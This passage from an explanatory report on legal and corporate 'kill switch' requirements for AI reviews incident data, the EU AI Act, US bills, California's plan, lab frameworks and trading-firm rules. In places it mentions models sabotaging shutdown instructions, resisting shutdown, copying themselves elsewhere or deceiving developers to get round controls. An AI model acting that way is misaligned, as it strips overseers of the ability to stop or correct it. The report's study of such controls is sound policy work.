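| Physical harm | 20% |
| Systems that were not agents | 87% |
| Systems that assisted a human decision | 58% |
| Agents | 14% |

For agents, the usual problem was that nobody had built a working stop. This fits the incidents in which staff had authority but no control that reached everything. But "agent" here includes vehicles and robots, and only six of the 30 technical gaps among agents involved software agents, so the table is weak evidence about a company's refund agent.

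The classification is also less certain than the percentages suggest. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Since most cases involved no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the models' 80% agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. On whether a stop had been feasible, they agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and his own judgement, then checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had chosen hard cases to check, so the overall error rate is probably lower.

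Under Perez's coding rules, harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms counts as a legal gap, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either. A reader who gave more weight to the technical obstacle would move many cases out of that category.

The database also catalogues things that went wrong, so it may leave out cases where an engineer halted an agent before it hurt anyone. The 80% is therefore not the failure rate of stops in general. The May 2026 version predates the Hugging Face break-in. The study is most useful for showing that a stop can be missing for different reasons, and a law that gives someone the authority to stop a system won't help if the system has no stop control.

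### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Even without those, only seven of 27, about a quarter, contain such a requirement.

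Some of the seven have little to do with emergencies. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, gives a supplier 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but doesn't specify which agency should act. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order them to do so.

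The survey covers rules written for AI, so it omits vehicle codes, including California's rules for driverless cars. A company may also have a duty to stop a system under laws that don't mention AI.

A rule that only requires an emergency stop to exist is the easiest to satisfy and covers the least. The law can also require people to train in using the stop and to rehearse it, and require someone to check the results. Few of the AI rules require all of this.

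### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Suppliers must build these systems so that overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. The supplier's instructions must explain the oversight measures. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

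The Act therefore requires a stop button and trained people, but not a drill. For most high-risk uses, the supplier assesses whether its own system meets the requirements before selling it. A supplier could comply in good faith even if nobody at the customer's office has ever pressed the button. Perez adds that public authorities can force a product off the market but can't order anyone to use the button.

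The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A company should check the amended Act for the date that applies to its system, but a later date doesn't reduce the risk of leaving a runaway agent without a working stop.

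The Act also doesn't define a safe state. A rail accident in July 2013 showed regulators how much that can matter. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with detailed orders on securing unattended trains. A comparable rule for AI agents might list the scheduled jobs and credentials that staff must cancel before leaving a stopped agent overnight.

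In the United States, the closest federal text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to have and apply mechanisms to override or deactivate a misbehaving AI system, and to make sure people understand their responsibilities. It sets no time limit and does not require drills or outside checks.

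### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to be able to stop their systems. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Their developers would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities, or shut a model down.

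The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied, after which officials could inspect.

That inspection comes after an order, too late to prevent the harm caused by a broken control. Anadolu Agency does not mention any duty to train staff or rehearse beforehand. "As soon as practicable" is also vaguer than California's driverless-car rules, which give companies limits in seconds and minutes. A useful amendment would require each developer to time a shutdown every year and report the result to the department.

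The bill went to a House subcommittee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He also proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

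A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The November elections may help all three bills. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks kill switches might attract large majorities from both parties in the new Congress, though he is less sure about them than about some other measures. He adds that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

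### California's plan for outside checks

California has gone furthest towards requiring independent checks of emergency stops. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September, directed a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The recommendations were to include a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying its effectiveness on an ongoing basis. The order did not require any company to build such a switch.

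The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that each large developer have a tested shutdown plan, checked by an independent evaluator. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says companies would also have to look for weaknesses in their own plans by testing whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and whether outsiders could reach the controls. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, says the plans would cover training runs and agents as well as user access, and that companies would prepare them with their cloud providers.

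This is much better than only requiring a switch, but it doesn't specify whether the tests would involve the people on duty. Staff respond faster than usual when they expect a drill, so a law could require at least one unannounced test a year.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggested that state officials assign the evaluations instead. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

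None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and an ordinary bill passed next year would take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds vote in both houses could bring it into force immediately, but Wiblin expects the strongest rules to have more trouble reaching that majority.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. New York will do so from January 2027. Neither law lets the agency that receives the reports stop an AI system.

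### What the laboratories promise

The leading laboratories' safety frameworks mostly cover unfinished or unreleased models. Perez found no commitment in any of three frameworks to halt a model already running.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about what its competitors are doing. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company withholds release if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

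Even a promise to halt development can cover only part of the work. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It continued developing Astra, but moved the model to isolated test environments and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls.

Microsoft's older Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, has a more practical requirement. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. This is close to requiring them to report the operating time of a stop. Perez notes that the standard assumes a system can be interrupted but doesn't require anyone to build that ability.

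The frameworks are a poor guide to what the laboratories do. OpenAI built Control Room and adopted a 30-minute pause rule, though its framework required neither. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back one model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April; it had announced neither at the time. But a company can drop a practice that is not in its framework without announcing it, so outsiders have reason to want these measures included.

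### Trading firms' kill switches

Financial regulators have been writing rules for runaway software for much longer. The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. It requires them to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they are connected to. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill control or be able to contact someone who does.

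The regulation also addresses the other steps of a stop. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Firms must have a policy for using the kill control, train staff in their emergency arrangements, and test those arrangements every year. They must also run annual stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The regulation does not require anyone to press the kill control during a test, but it otherwise covers most of what the AI rules leave out.

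The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above set limits, to review those controls at least once a year, and to have the chief executive certify them. It doesn't mention a kill switch. In its case against Knight Capital, the SEC objected that the chief executive had certified that the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied. An AI company could sign a similar certificate by stating that it "maintains a shutdown process".

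| Rule | Status | A stop must exist | People must train | Someone must exercise it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes | Yes | No drill required | Usually the supplier, before sale |
| NIST Manage 2.4 | Voluntary | Yes | Responsibilities understood | No | Nobody outside |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | None described | None described | Officials, after an order |
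| California's plan | Recommendation | Yes | None described | Yes | An independent evaluator |
| EU trading rule | Law | Yes | Yes | Emergency plans, yearly | The firm's own staff, and regulators |
| US market access rule | Law | Limits on orders | Not specifically | Yearly review | The chief executive, and regulators |

Detailed rules don't prevent every failure. Requiring a kill control, for example, doesn't fix weaknesses in noticing a problem and deciding what to do, which were Citigroup's weaknesses in 2022. On 2 May that year, a trader at the bank in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Some of the bank's controls blocked part of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. The bank already had to have a kill control, because Britain had kept the EU's trading rules after leaving the Union.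 British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings in it, and that the bank's monitoring staff took too long to escalate alerts.

Trading systems are also easier to stop cleanly than most AI agents. An unexecuted order is well defined, and an exchange can cancel it without leaving anything half-written in a database. Lawmakers can copy the yearly test and the duty to keep someone within reach of the control, but each company would still have to work out what its own agent leaves behind when it is stopped.

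### The case against legal kill switches

A shutdown order can also do a lot of damage. Hospitals, banks and search engines may depend on the model that an official wants to stop, and Paul's objection about prescriptions is fair against a rule that covers everything. When Anthropic withdrew two models under a government order in June 2026, every user lost access, although the order targeted foreign nationals.

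The harm can also outlast the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a court blocked the suspension as too broad, and the government replaced it with another to the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

There is a good argument for stops smaller than a full shutdown, and two proposals allow for them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials begin by restricting one capability, and could require developers to switch dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. California's report would limit officials to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and require them to lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order under either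 proposal would disrupt a hospital less if its staff had practised working without the model.

Officials might also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company they dislike. California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. That sequence is reasonable in a real emergency, but a company hit by a bad order would lose customers while it waited for a judge. Wiblin expects legal challenges over free speech and due process.

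Another risk is that criminals or foreign governments could attack a control that can switch off a service with millions of users. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with each company, so the government would hold no master switch that someone could steal. Companies would still have to protect their own controls while ensuring that an engineer who needs one at night can use it.

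The hardest objection to answer is that once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and the developer cannot shut down those copies. Al Bayan reports that California's own experts concede this about models already on independent outside servers. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a full shutdown to cover all derivatives of a model that the developer controlled, but no others.

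Stopping such a copy would require going to whoever runs the computer. Perez found no AI law in force that covers halting an agent at the level of its servers, chips or power supply, and proposes emergency legal powers over that infrastructure. These would help with a copy in a commercial data centre, whose owner can be identified and contacted, but would do little about one on someone's home computer. A developer therefore has to consider, before publishing a model's weights, whether it could accept never being able to stop the model.
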